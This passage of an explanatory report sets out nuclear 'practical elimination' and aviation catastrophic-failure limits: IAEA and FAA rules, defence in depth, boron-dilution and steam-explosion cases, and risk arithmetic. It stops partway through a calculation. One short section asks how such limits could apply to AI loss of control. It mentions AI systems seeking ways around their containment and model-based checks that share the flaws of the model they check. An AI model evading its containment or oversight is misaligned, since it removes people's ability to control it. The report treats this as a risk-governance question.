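# Practical elimination of large reactor releases and the one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic aircraft failures, and what they offer as limits on AI loss of control

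## Two rules that set catastrophe apart from ordinary risk

In nuclear power and civil aviation, one accident can kill many people, and regulators in both industries have separate rules for the worst accidents. The designer of a new reactor must "practically eliminate" any accident that would release a large amount of radioactivity, or release radioactivity before people nearby could get to safety. The manufacturer of an airliner must show that each failure capable of destroying the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which regulators put at about one in a billion per flight hour. On its face, neither rule lets a company argue that its machine is useful enough to justify a somewhat higher chance of disaster.

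### The official wording

The nuclear rule comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that writes safety standards for reactors. Its *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016) requires reactor designs to ensure that the possibility of conditions arising that could lead to an early or a large radioactive release is "practically eliminated". The standards do not by themselves bind member states, but most member states draw on them for their national regulations.

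A companion guide, the IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, published in 2024, defines the terms:

- An early release is one that calls for protective action outside the site, such as evacuation, when that action is unlikely to be fully effective in time.
- A large release is one against which protective actions limited in time and area are not enough to protect people and the environment.
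- Practical elimination means showing that the accident sequence is physically impossible or, "with a high level of confidence", extremely unlikely to arise.

The agency does not specify a frequency for "extremely unlikely" or a quantity of radioactivity for "large", and states set different values for both. A release counts as large or early if the emergency response cannot cope with it.

The aviation rule is American law, section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards for transport-category aeroplanes (broadly, airliners and larger business jets), and European regulators use matching terms. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, explains how to comply in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is not legally binding. Under the rule as stated there, designers must ensure that a catastrophic failure condition in any system "is extremely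 improbable and does not result from a single failure". A failure condition is a state of the aircraft resulting from one or more failures or errors, judged together with the phase of flight and the weather. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. "Extremely improbable" means that the condition is not expected to occur in the total operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. This means an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less, a figure that British regulators reached in work that began with Concorde.

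The FAA allows a "major" failure condition, one that significantly reduces safety margins, at a frequency of around one in 100,000 per flight hour. The limit is one in ten million for a "hazardous" condition, which may kill a small number of people, and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. These limits follow a single scale, with each step up in severity cutting the permitted frequency by a factor of a hundred, but the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions. If the failure of one part would bring down the aircraft, the design is unacceptable even if that part is very reliable. The exceptions are narrow, chiefly for failures so implausible that any experienced engineer would rule them out.

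### How a reactor confines its radioactivity

When uranium atoms split, they leave radioactive fragments in the fuel that keep producing heat after the reactor shuts down. Fuel that loses its cooling can therefore melt hours or days after the chain reaction has stopped. In the water-cooled plants that the IAEA's standards mainly cover, four barriers stand between the fragments and the public. The first is the solid fuel material, which holds most of the fragments. The second is the cladding, the sealed metal tubes around the fuel. The third is the vessel and pipes of the cooling circuit, which enclose the cladding. The fourth is the containment, a strong and nearly leak-tight structure around the circuit.

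Barriers can fail, so designers and operators surround them with successive layers of protection, each meant to work if the one before it fails. The IAEA divides this approach, called defence in depth, into five levels.

| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Robust design, high-quality construction, operating limits |
| 2 | Detect failures and bring abnormal operation back under control | Control and protection systems, monitoring, procedures for abnormal operation |
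| 3 | Control accidents before the core melts | Safety systems, emergency operating procedures |
| 4 | Limit the consequences if the core does melt | Equipment that protects the containment, guidelines for severe accidents |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a significant release | Emergency centres and plans, on and off the site |

Some states assign level 3 to accidents that involve several simultaneous failures but no melting, while others group them with melting accidents at level 4.

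Practical elimination belongs to level 4. If the fuel melts while the containment is open for refuelling and the crew cannot close it in time, or while a broken pipe carries coolant past the containment, no level 4 equipment can hold the radioactivity in. The emergency services at level 5 then face more than limited measures can handle. The only remedy is to prevent such accidents from starting, and the designer has to demonstrate that the design does so. The IAEA presents practical elimination as an addition to the five levels and warns against using it as a substitute for them.

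### From a rate to a number of accidents

Both industries express risk as a rate. A reactor-year is one reactor over one year, and a flight hour is one aircraft flying for one hour. To turn a rate into an expected number of events, multiply it by the exposure:

expected events = rate × total reactor-years (or flight hours)

A fleet of 400 reactors running for 50 years accumulates 20,000 reactor-years. If each reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per year of a large release, the expected number of releases is 0.02. At one in 10,000 per year, it is 2. The expected number is an average, which can exceed one, so it is not a probability. If releases occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N), where N is the expected number. This chance is about 2 per cent for N = 0.02 and about 86 per cent for N = 2.

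The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 90 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour would then produce 0.09 expected events, which fits the verbal definition that the condition is not expected to occur in the life of the fleet. But the limit applies to each failure condition separately, and an airliner has many. Ten conditions at the limit would produce 0.9 expected events in total.

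Averages can also hide risk. When a fault is dangerous in only one phase of flight, the FAA has the applicant divide the probability per flight by one hour instead of by the length of the flight. For example, a fault that matters only at landing might have a five-in-a-billion chance of causing a crash on any one flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that would be 0.5 in a billion per hour, which is within the one-in-a-billion limit. Under the FAA's rule it is five in a billion, and the fault fails.

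The two industries' figures also can't be compared directly, because aviation's is per hour and the nuclear one is per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so one in a billion per hour is roughly one in 114,000 per year of continuous operation. A target of one in a million per reactor-year is therefore stricter over the same running time, even though it looks looser.

### Independence, and what its absence does to the arithmetic

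Nobody builds a single component that fails once in a billion hours and then proves it by testing. Engineers get to such numbers by combining parts and multiplying, and one of the FAA's examples has the sum in its simplest form. A backup may have failed without anyone knowing, which engineers call a latent failure, and inspections keep the chance of that at any moment to one in 1,000. The main component fails once in a million hours. The aircraft is lost only if both are out of action:

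1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 per hour = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely. If one in every hundred failures of the main component comes from a fault in a power supply it shares with the backup, those faults alone disable both parts once in 100 million hours. Adding the cases where both parts fail by coincidence brings the total to about 11 per billion hours, eleven times the limit. When a single cause disables parts that were assumed to be independent, it is called a common-cause failure.

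Shared causes of failure are often mundane. The FAA lists leaking fluids, small fires, a sensor that supplies several systems, and maintenance mistakes; the IAEA adds undetected design and manufacturing errors. Designers respond by physically separating equipment, or by using different kinds of equipment for the same job so that one flaw cannot disable both. For aircraft, the FAA counts any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic. The nuclear standard is less strict. It calls for levels of defence that are independent "as far as is practicable", and the IAEA concedes that full independence may be difficult to achieve.

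### Four ways to weigh a catastrophe

The two rules address a problem about trade-offs. In a hypothetical case, a large release would cost society 100 billion dollars, and a new valve would cut the chance of one over the plant's life by one in 100,000. The valve costs 2 million dollars.

Expected-value weighing multiplies each outcome by its probability and compares the totals. The valve costs 2 million dollars and prevents an expected loss of 1 million (a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing 100 billion), so the owner leaves it out. The method is consistent, and people sensibly treat most risks this way. But the decision then depends on the two numbers that are hardest to know, the probability of an accident that has perhaps never happened and the cost of a disaster. An owner who wants to save the 2 million has an incentive to underestimate both.

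A consideration with lexical priority outranks all others, however large they are. The name comes from dictionary order, where a difference in the first letter settles which word comes first, whatever letters follow. If reducing risk has lexical priority, the owner must buy the valve, even if it costs 2 billion dollars. Few people accept this for real decisions, because even the smallest reduction in risk would then override every other good.

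A quasi-lexical rule puts preventing a catastrophe ahead of cost only until the risk falls below a threshold. If the threshold is a one-in-a-million chance of a release per year, the owner of a plant above it must buy the valve or some other improvement, whatever the price. Once the plant is below the threshold, the owner may weigh cost again.

The last standard is "reasonably practicable", a phrase that the IAEA uses repeatedly but does not define. In law, it usually means that the owner must make an improvement unless the cost or difficulty is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The owner would normally have to install a valve that costs twice the loss it prevents, but not one that costs two hundred times as much.

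The one-in-a-billion limit looks quasi-lexical, since an aircraft must meet it before cost is considered. Practical elimination is harder to classify. Its threshold, "extremely unlikely", is a judgement, and the IAEA's definition covers only accident sequences whose consequences cannot be mitigated "by reasonably practicable means", so deciding which sequences it covers already involves some weighing of cost and difficulty.

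### Why the question has reached AI

AI loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. People who work on AI risk have begun to ask whether rules like those for nuclear plants or aircraft could govern it, because it raises the same difficulty to a greater degree. The harm could be very large and hard to reverse, it would fall on many people who had no say in the decision, and there is no accident record from which to estimate its probability. A developer weighing expected values must therefore guess at the most important figures, while the commercial benefits of going ahead are much easier to estimate.

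In its fundamental safety principles, the IAEA traces the worst harm from nuclear activities to "the loss of control over a nuclear reactor core" or another source of radiation. Loss of control means something different for AI, because an AI system might look for a way around its containment, while a reactor core follows physical laws that engineers can write down. Independence is also a problem, because a second copy of a model, used to check the first, is likely to share its flaws. A frequency limit also needs a unit of exposure, which for AI could be a year of operation, a deployed model, a training run or a single task. The same rate would permit very different numbers of disasters depending on the unit chosen.

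## What practical elimination requires of a new reactor

The term "practically eliminated" dates from 1993, when French and German experts were setting safety objectives for the pressurised water reactors, the most common type, that their countries expected to run in the early 21st century. IRSN's *The “practical elimination” approach of accident situations for water-cooled nuclear power reactors* (2020), a position paper from France's institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, traces the idea to the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. After them, there was international agreement that the next generation of reactors had to be much safer, and research on melted fuel had advanced far enough to make that look possible. Besides preventing core melts, designers would equip the plant to hold one inside the containment, which is how level 4 of defence in depth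 came about.

For some core melts, however, nobody could find equipment that could be shown to work. These were fast, energetic events that could break the containment before people nearby had time to leave. The experts wanted to eliminate them, but nobody can strictly prove that an accident will never happen unless it is physically impossible. They settled on the term "practically eliminated", meaning that the designer would take all reasonable measures and the regulator would agree that the accident had become extremely unlikely.

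The technical guidelines that French and German experts adopted in 2000 sorted core melts by pressure. Designers had to rule out melts that happen while the cooling circuit is at high pressure, because molten fuel can then spray out of the reactor vessel and violently heat the atmosphere in the containment. For melts at low pressure, they had to limit the release so that the public would need only very limited protective measures. Later texts still separate accidents to exclude from accidents to withstand, but no longer mainly by pressure.

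### From an objective to a legal duty

In 1996 INSAG, the IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety, wrote that advanced designs would have "essentially eliminated" accidents in which the containment fails early, and in 1999 the group adopted the Franco-German term. The IAEA put the concept into a guide on containment design in 2004, as a recommendation ("should"). In 2012 it added the concept to its requirements for new plants, which it phrases as obligations ("shall") and revised in 2016. Its 2024 guide explains how a designer can meet the requirement.

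The Franco-German guidelines and INSAG's 1999 text dealt with releases that were both large and early. The IAEA's current requirements are broader and cover releases that are either large or early, so a late release also counts if it is large enough.

Regulators in western Europe coordinate through the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA). In October 2008, WENRA members asked their working group on reactors to consider numerical safety goals, but the seven objectives WENRA published in 2010 are qualitative. According to WENRA's *Safety of new NPP designs* (2013), the regulators chose qualitative wording to push designers towards greater safety than they expect of existing plants. One objective calls for the practical elimination of core melts that would lead to early or large releases. For all other core melts, the plant needs equipment that limits the area and duration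 of protective measures.

The European Union amended its Nuclear Safety Directive in 2014. Member states must now ensure that designers of new nuclear installations aim to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid early and large releases, which the directive describes in much the same terms as the IAEA. The Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, an international statement of principles, sets the same objective for new power plants. The directive does not mention practical elimination or set a standard of proof for meeting its objective. WENRA's *Practical Elimination Applied to New NPP designs*, a 2019 report, treats practical elimination as the way to demonstrate that a design meets the objective. A French order of February 2012 had already made the standard of proof binding for large releases that develop too fast to protect the public in time.

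### Why the concept covers only what cannot be mitigated

Once the regulator accepts a claim of practical elimination, IRSN notes, nobody has to study the accident's consequences in detail or include them in the formal safety demonstration. If designers could make this claim for any accident that looked improbable, they could leave out the equipment that limits the damage. The IAEA therefore limits the concept to accidents that the plant cannot reasonably mitigate. IRSN would not accept the claim without discussion if the designer had provided no means of limiting the accident's consequences.

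A plant's design partly determines which accidents it can mitigate. Some new reactors have a core catcher, which holds and cools molten fuel that has penetrated the reactor vessel. If the catcher works, the plant can withstand an accident that might otherwise breach the bottom of the containment.

French plants store spent fuel in a pool outside the containment, on the grounds that accidents there develop slowly and staff would be able to intervene. IRSN concedes that equipment to limit the release from fuel melting in a pool is technically conceivable. But because the pool is outside the containment, such a melt would cause a very large release, so the designer has to practically eliminate it. According to the IAEA, the designer would still have to do so if the pool were inside, because the damaged fuel could generate a large amount of hydrogen and melt through the pool's lining, and a large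 release could eventually follow.

### Finding the accidents

The procedure in the IAEA's 2024 guide begins with two searches, one top-down and one bottom-up. In the top-down search, the designer lists the physical phenomena that could defeat the containment, such as a hydrogen explosion, and identifies the accidents that could produce them. In the bottom-up search, the designer goes through every chain of failures that could end in a severe accident and asks what loads the containment would face and where radioactivity could leak out. The bottom-up search is broader and can find sequences that a list of phenomena misses.

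Both searches have to cover every building that holds nuclear fuel and every normal operating mode, including refuelling, when the containment's large equipment hatches may be open.

The search may turn up many sequences, so the designer sorts them into a limited number of cases, each severe enough to represent others like it. The IAEA lists five general groups.

| Group | Examples | How the radioactivity gets out |
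|---|---|---|
| Prompt core damage with early containment failure | The reactor vessel breaks; the chain reaction surges out of control | The event that wrecks the core also leads quickly to failure of the containment |
| Early containment failure | Molten fuel sprays out at high pressure; a large steam explosion; a gas explosion | Energy from the melting core breaks the containment |
| Late containment failure | Molten fuel eats through the concrete base; the containment loses its cooling for a long time; a gas explosion | The containment holds at first and gives way later |
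| Containment bypass | A pipe carries leaking coolant outside; steam generator tubes rupture; fuel melts while the containment is open | The radioactivity takes a route around or through the open containment |
| Fuel damage in the storage pool | The pool loses its water or its cooling | A pool outside the containment has no such barrier around it; fuel melting in a pool inside can eventually defeat the containment |

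A steam explosion can occur when molten fuel drops into water and boils it almost instantly. The explosive gases are mainly hydrogen, which forms when very hot cladding reacts with steam, and carbon monoxide, which forms when molten fuel attacks concrete. Steam generator tubes separate the reactor's radioactive cooling water from the water that makes steam for the turbine, so a broken tube opens a path out of the containment.

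The designer doesn't have to practically eliminate every sequence in these groups. The IAEA acknowledges that reasonable technical means could deal with molten fuel breaching the base or with a long loss of cooling. Some bypass routes may also naturally trap enough radioactivity to meet the safety goal. If the designer takes such a sequence off the list for practical elimination, they must show that the mitigation is effective and reliable enough.

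### From safety provisions to a documented case

For each sequence still on the list, the designer chooses safety provisions, meaning equipment and operating arrangements that would interrupt it. The IAEA expects these provisions to be technically and industrially proven, with margins for uncertainty. The designer must also look for drawbacks in them that might appear only once the plant is running.

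The remedy for a high-pressure core melt is to release the pressure before molten fuel escapes from the vessel, but this creates new problems. An automatic system might release the pressure by mistake during normal operation, so pressurised water reactors use simple devices that operators activate when needed. At Flamanville 3 in France, for example, operators have to open the valves. The case for practical elimination then depends partly on the operators, and the designer has to show that they would have clear information, suitable training, enough time and workable conditions. The IAEA recommends keeping the number of essential operator actions low. The designer must also check that the sudden release of pressure would not itself damage the containment.

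The designer assigns each provision to the level of defence in depth at which it would stop the sequence, and applies the engineering rules for that level. If a provision uses electricity or cooling from another system, that system has to be equally reliable, unless the provision can work without it.

The designer must then demonstrate practical elimination case by case, because evidence that a steel vessel will not break does little to show that a crew can close a hatch in time. The IAEA prefers proof that an event is physically impossible to proof that it is extremely unlikely. At this stage the designer cannot skip any of the listed phenomena merely because it seems improbable.

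The designer then sets out the argument in the plant's safety analysis report, covering the search method, the provisions and the supporting analyses. If there were several options, the designer should also document the reasons for the final choice. After the plant opens, operators test and inspect the equipment, since the claim holds only while that equipment performs as the design assumes.

The IAEA and IRSN both want this process to begin early in the design, when safety features are more feasible to add. IRSN also regards any agreement between designer and regulator as temporary, because it reflects what engineers knew and could build at the time. Periodic safety reviews can reopen the agreement.

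### Why containment and emergency plans remain

The IAEA requires the designer to assume that the core melts, however unlikely a melt is estimated to be, and to build a containment that can withstand it. The designer selects a representative set of core melts, severe enough to cover the milder ones, and uses them to decide what the containment and the level 4 equipment must withstand. After any of these accidents, protective actions limited in time and area must be enough to protect the public, and there must be time to take them. Because the design assumes a melt, the containment still offers protection if the estimated frequency is wrong.

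A new reactor therefore has to withstand the core melts that engineers can manage and exclude the rest. The exception is damage to fuel in the storage pool, which designers have to practically eliminate, so the IAEA does not ask them to assume that it happens and plan for the consequences.

Practical elimination also does not remove the need for emergency preparedness, as the 2024 guide states outright. The IAEA's requirements aim to limit, or even eliminate "in technical terms", the need for off-site protective action, but they still allow the authorities to demand it. According to IRSN, an applicant in France has to demonstrate results for levels 1 to 4 by showing that the plant meets its safety objectives. For level 5, which the operator shares with government, the duty is essentially to have the means of response in place.

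### Where regulators differ

All WENRA countries apply practical elimination to early failures of the confinement, whether the initial event or the melting core causes them, but only some also apply it to late failures. IRSN argues against doing so. When pressure builds up gradually or molten fuel slowly erodes the base, the course of the accident is less uncertain and the operator has some time to act. The designer can therefore provide mitigation and show that it is sufficient, and IRSN holds that the designer must do so. This narrower use of the concept can be more demanding, because it prevents a designer from dismissing a slow failure as too unlikely to need mitigation.

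WENRA and the IAEA treat core melts in broadly the same way but differ on accidents in which the core doesn't melt. When several safety systems fail together but the core stays intact, WENRA expects little or no off-site radiological impact. The IAEA's requirements place such accidents in the same broad category as core melts, for which limited protective action is acceptable, although its 2024 guide lets states set stricter limits. For some of its design expectations, WENRA adopts the gross-disproportion test of what is "reasonably practicable" and puts the burden of proof on the utility.

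States define early and large releases differently. Some define an early release separately for each site, based on how quickly local authorities could protect people. Others define a large release as one far above the limit they accept for a core melt.

The Dutch regulator ANVS's *Handreiking VOBK*, a draft guideline issued for consultation in August 2025, classes a release as large if it would require evacuation beyond 10 kilometres from the site boundary and sheltering beyond 20 kilometres. ANVS took these distances from the emergency zones around the Borssele nuclear plant and warned that they might change. To decide how much time the emergency measures need, applicants would consult the local "safety region", the body that coordinates emergency services. The draft defines "extremely unlikely" as less than one in a million per year. The Franco-German guidelines had ruled out proving practical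 elimination by a general probability limit, but ANVS's figure probably only supplements the engineering case, because ANVS also uses the IAEA's guides as a reference.

The draft also covers small modular reactors, which produce much less power than conventional plants and which manufacturers intend to build largely in factories. ANVS would apply the IAEA's design requirements to them, including practical elimination. Applicants could take into account a 2023 IAEA review of which requirements may not suit small reactors or reactors without water cooling. The IAEA wrote its 2024 guide mainly for water-cooled plants and attaches a similar caution to it. Parts of the five-group list may not apply to other designs. For example, molten fuel cannot cause a steam explosion without water, and a different coolant may create hazards that the list omits.

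Measuring a release by distance also creates a problem with small reactors. They hold less fuel than large ones, and some may be unable to release enough radioactive material to force evacuation beyond 10 kilometres. The designer of such a reactor could meet this part of the Dutch guideline by pointing to how little radioactive material it contains, even if an accident could still force people closer to the plant to leave. Protection for those people would then depend on other Dutch rules, such as the legal limits on individual and group risk.

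## Showing that a release is physically impossible

The IAEA prefers proof that a release is physically impossible, but it sets strict conditions for claiming this. The designer has to show that the inherent characteristics of the reactor rule out the accident sequence "by the laws of nature". The plant must also always perform its fundamental safety functions, which are to control the chain reaction, remove heat and confine radioactivity. The proof cannot rely on operators' actions or on active components, meaning equipment that needs power, a signal or moving parts to work, such as pumps and motor-driven valves.

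Suppose an accident becomes dangerous only if more than 10 cubic metres of water reach the core. If the only source is a tank that holds 8 cubic metres and can't be refilled, no fault can deliver more than that. If the source is a 300-cubic-metre tank with a valve that closes after releasing 8 cubic metres, the limit depends on the valve. Valves sometimes stick open, so the designer can argue only that this is improbable.

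The IAEA's guide gives several examples in an annex, with a warning that states differ over both the list and the details.

### Cores that damp their own power

A sudden surge in the chain reaction can destroy the fuel, the cladding and other barriers. But in most water-cooled reactors, a rise in power tends to reverse itself. As the fuel heats up, its uranium-238 captures more neutrons without splitting. As the water heats up, it becomes less dense and slows fewer neutrons to the speeds at which they readily split uranium-235. Both effects, which engineers call negative feedback, reduce the power without any action by operators or equipment.

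The IAEA accepts this as physical impossibility if the feedback suppresses any increase in power under every possible combination of power, coolant pressure, coolant temperature and concentration of neutron absorber. The absorber concentration matters because operators of pressurised water reactors dissolve boron, which absorbs neutrons, in the coolant. Water expands when heated and carries some of the boron out of the core, so with enough boron in the water, heating it can raise the power instead of lowering it. Feedback also varies between designs. In the Chernobyl reactor, boiling coolant increased the power.

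Even a core with negative feedback is vulnerable to cold water. The same feedback that lowers the power when the water heats up raises it when the water cools, and cold water without boron raises it further.

### How much unborated water a core can take

Reactivity measures how far a core is from sustaining a chain reaction. If k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, then:

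reactivity = (k − 1) / k

A steady chain reaction has a reactivity of zero. Below zero the reaction dies out, and above zero it grows.

The following numbers are made up for illustration. A shut-down reactor has a reactivity of −0.050, so its margin is 0.050. Its coolant contains 2,000 parts per million (ppm) of boron, and each ppm lost adds 0.0001 to the reactivity. A body of unborated water, called a slug, has collected in a section of pipework that holds 10 cubic metres, so it cannot be larger than that. The slug mixes evenly with 40 cubic metres of borated coolant on its way to the core.

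1. Boron after mixing: 2,000 × 40 / (40 + 10) = 1,600 ppm
2. Reactivity added: (2,000 − 1,600) × 0.0001 = 0.040
3. Margin left: 0.050 − 0.040 = 0.010

The chain reaction does not restart. With the same mixing, a slug would have to be 13.3 cubic metres to use up the margin. This result depends heavily on two of the assumptions.

| Illustrative case | Slug | Borated water it mixes with | Boron after mixing | Reactivity added | Result |
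|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slug, good mixing | 10 m³ | 40 m³ | 1,600 ppm | 0.040 | 0.010 below zero |
| One slug, poor mixing | 10 m³ | 20 m³ | 1,333 ppm | 0.067 | 0.017 above zero |
| Two slugs at once | 20 m³ | 40 m³ | 1,333 ppm | 0.067 | 0.017 above zero |

A core becomes "prompt critical" above a reactivity of roughly 0.007. The neutrons released at the instant of fission can then sustain the chain reaction without the small share released later, and the power can multiply within a fraction of a second until feedback stops the rise.

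The volume limit is therefore conclusive only when combined with a claim about mixing, which depends on how fast the water moves and the shape of the vessel. Slugs also mix unevenly, so engineers look for the lowest boron concentration that reaches the core, not the average.

### The argument in a real design

Regulators examined an argument of this kind for the EPR, the design of Flamanville 3. If a small pipe breaks, steam from the core can leave its boron behind and condense in the steam generators, and the nearly pure water can collect in the pipework below. Once emergency pumps refill the circuit, temperature differences restart the coolant's circulation, which carries this water towards the core. This can happen only for a narrow range of break sizes, because smaller breaks never interrupt the circulation and larger ones prevent it from restarting.

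*Common Position on EPR Boron Dilution* (2018) sets out the shared view of the Chinese, Finnish, French, Swedish and British regulators in the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP). The EPR has four cooling loops, but its designers counted the slug of diluted water from only one, because circulation restarted in different loops at different times in experiments at the PKL test rig. They predicted the mixing with a computer model that they had checked against a one-fifth-scale copy of the EPR's vessel.

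The French regulator was not satisfied, because the scale-model tests left out some important effects, such as the difference in density between a hot slug and the water around it, and nobody had shown that the designers had found the worst combination of assumptions. The British regulator's review concluded that computer codes had difficulty predicting the size of a slug, and recommended giving more weight to the PKL results. But PKL is a model of a different reactor, at full height but with 1/145 of the volume, and its emergency injection system differs from the EPR's, so the British regulator also wanted evidence that the results applied to the EPR.

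At the French regulator's request, the designers calculated what would happen if two slugs of 25 cubic metres each arrived together. In the calculation, the core became prompt critical but the fuel was not damaged, and the regulator accepted the safety case on that basis. According to MDEP, the five regulators jointly considered the evidence adequate, although they thought further work on the uncertainties would be useful outside Finland and France.

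The designers first argued that the chain reaction would not restart, but the French regulator accepted a different argument, that a restart would not damage the fuel. The second argument is enough to rule out a large release, but it depends on calculations of how the core and fuel behave during a power surge, and no longer on a simple limit on volume. The designers used best-estimate assumptions for much of that work, alongside pessimistic ones for the slugs and the flow.

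Finland would not count a reactor in that condition as shut down. Its rules require k to stay below 0.995 after allowing for uncertainties. In the illustrative case above, that rule would reduce the largest tolerable slug from 13.3 to 11.6 cubic metres.

*Unmitigated Boron Dilution Events in a PWR*, an earlier study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, also found that a power surge could occur before physical processes ended it. The study modelled a typical shut-down pressurised water reactor whose coolant loses boron while nobody intervenes. Power could approach 20 per cent of the normal operating level, but the coolant could absorb the heat without a large rise in temperature. Natural circulation would eventually bring in enough borated water to end the surge.

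### Water from outside the circuit

Unborated water can also enter from systems connected to the reactor. EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the pre-construction safety report for the British EPR, lists more than 20 possible routes. Simple physical facts rule out a few of them. For example, one auxiliary system has no connection to a significant source of pure water, and flushing the chemical tanks adds too little water to matter.

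Most of the other routes involve ordinary faults and mistakes, such as an operator setting the wrong boron concentration, a heat exchanger tube bursting, or a maintenance crew leaving pure water in the pipes. When the main coolant pumps are off, a slug of low-boron water can form, and starting a pump could then drive it into the core. Four boron meters measure the concentration in the water that the charging pumps deliver, and if it falls too low, an automatic system switches the pumps to a borated supply.

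For four of the five groups of faults, though, the only protection against a slug already in the circuit was the operators' procedure for starting the main pumps. EDF and AREVA doubted that a manual procedure was reliable enough and proposed an interlock. It would stop operators from starting the first pump until the plant had drawn water out of that pump's loop for an hour at 36 cubic metres per hour. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, expected the design changes to improve safety significantly.

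Meters, valves and interlocks are active components, so under the IAEA's later guide they could not support a claim of physical impossibility. EDF and AREVA did not make that claim, but estimated how often each fault would occur and concluded that the remaining risk was insignificant. The boron meters' automatic response and the interlock run on the same digital platform, so one failure could disable both. EDF and AREVA replied that nobody would start a pump with the platform out of service, which is an assumption about operators.

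The IAEA does not fully separate the two kinds of proof. Its annex treats a strictly limited volume of unborated water as an example of physical impossibility. But it adds that other design measures should support the argument, and that engineers can assess these measures partly by probability to show that a surge is extremely unlikely.

### When the core changes shape

All these calculations assume that the fuel and control rods are where the designer put them, but in a severe accident they may not be. In some reactors the control rods melt at a lower temperature than the fuel, so they can slump to the bottom of the core while the fuel is still standing. If unborated water then floods the vessel, the chain reaction can restart and produce heat continuously or in bursts. The designer has to show that a restart is extremely unlikely, considering the plant's equipment and accident procedures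 together, because the IAEA does not offer the option of showing that it is physically impossible.

In a pressurised heavy-water reactor, molten fuel cannot spray into the containment at high pressure. The reactor holds its fuel in many separate pressure tubes instead of one large vessel. If the fuel overheats badly, the tubes fail quickly and the pressure drops before much of the core can melt. A reactor with a single pressure vessel has to rely on valves to lower the pressure.

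The IAEA classes the pressure-tube case as one of physical impossibility. The claim is narrow, because the core can still melt at low pressure. It also depends on the tubes giving way before significant melting, which follows from their properties at high temperature. Engineers can measure these properties.

### Keeping molten fuel away from water

Steam explosions, which can occur when molten fuel meets water, are harder to rule out. This can happen inside the reactor vessel, when operators flood a damaged core or the melt falls into water at the bottom, or below the vessel, after the fuel melts through. Researchers have studied the triggers and energy of these explosions extensively, but the IAEA states that the risk "cannot be fully eliminated" for every core melt in which fuel might drop into water.

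The IAEA prefers designs in which molten fuel never drops into water. Some pressurised water reactors cool the vessel from outside to keep the melt in, and some new designs have a separate core catcher. In some boiling water reactors, however, the melt would fall into a pool below the vessel in every severe accident. The designer must then prove from the physics of each scenario that no steam explosion could damage the containment.

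This is consistent with the general warning only because the designer has to prove something narrower, that any explosion would be too weak to damage the containment. The proof then has to put an upper limit on the energy released, which depends on how much melt and water mix before the explosion starts. Cooling the vessel from outside surrounds it with water, so if the vessel fails anyway, the melt falls into the water that the designer wanted to keep it away from.

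The EPR's designers kept the space below the vessel dry. The chapter on practically eliminated situations in EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012) describes how narrow, shielded openings around the main coolant pipes restrict the entry of water, and how the core catcher sits in a remote, dead-end compartment. Water covers the melt only after the melt has spread out, and it flows in at a controlled rate that did not cause steam explosions in experiments.

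These features are mostly geometric. But a main coolant pipe could also burst from overheating and let water in. The designers rely on depressurisation to prevent that, so their case depends partly on valves working.

EDF and AREVA cannot keep the inside of the vessel dry, so they cite expert reviews and experiments in which the melt thrown upwards by a steam explosion had too little energy to break through the top of the vessel. They conclude that an explosion inside the vessel is "highly unlikely" to break the containment. They call steam explosions both inside and outside the vessel practically eliminated, but neither case is purely a proof of physical impossibility under the IAEA's later definitions.

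### Why so few cases qualify

The IAEA says that demonstrating physical impossibility is limited in practice to "very specific cases". This is largely because the demonstration cannot rely on active components or operator actions. Closing a containment hatch takes people and machinery. Isolating a leaking pipe usually takes a valve, and cooling a storage pool for months usually takes pumps or a supply of fresh water. A designer can make all of these very reliable, but each can fail without breaking any law of nature. The same is true of a steel reactor vessel, which may contain a flaw that inspectors missed.

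In the remaining cases, a fixed quantity, a shape or a material property decides the outcome. Even then, the designer has to cover every state the plant could be in, including unintended ones. This is sometimes feasible for a reactor core, because a few measurable variables describe its state. Feedback has to hold for all combinations of temperature, pressure, power and boron concentration. A volume limit has to account for every place where water could collect and every loop that might discharge at once. If the operator changes the type of fuel or alters the pipework, engineers have to check the proof again.

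## Showing that a release is extremely unlikely

When designers cannot show that an accident is physically impossible, they have to show with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely. Under the IAEA's 2024 guide, this case rests mainly on engineering assessment and deterministic analysis, supported by probabilistic assessment as far as is practicable.

In a deterministic analysis, engineers assume that a particular fault has happened and calculate whether the plant can cope. In a probabilistic safety assessment, they estimate how often an accident will happen by combining the failure probabilities of components, people and barriers. The IAEA does not consider the work finished just because the estimate meets a numerical target, and WENRA expects the designer to add any reasonably practicable measure that would lower the risk further, however low the probability already is.

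Safety provisions have to work in the heat, steam and radiation of the accident, and be independent enough that one fault cannot defeat several of them. If the designer or the regulator has set a frequency target for large or early releases, it applies to the combined frequency of all the accident sequences that lead to one, so a designer can't meet it by dividing one accident into many sequences that each fall below the target.

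### What "high level of confidence" adds

"Extremely unlikely" describes the accident, while "high level of confidence" describes the evidence about it. Suppose a designer calculates that a release will happen once in 10 million years. There is a 1 per cent chance that the calculation leaves out something important, in which case the true figure is once in 10,000 years. These numbers are made up, but the structure is common:

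0.99 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1.1/1,000,000 per year

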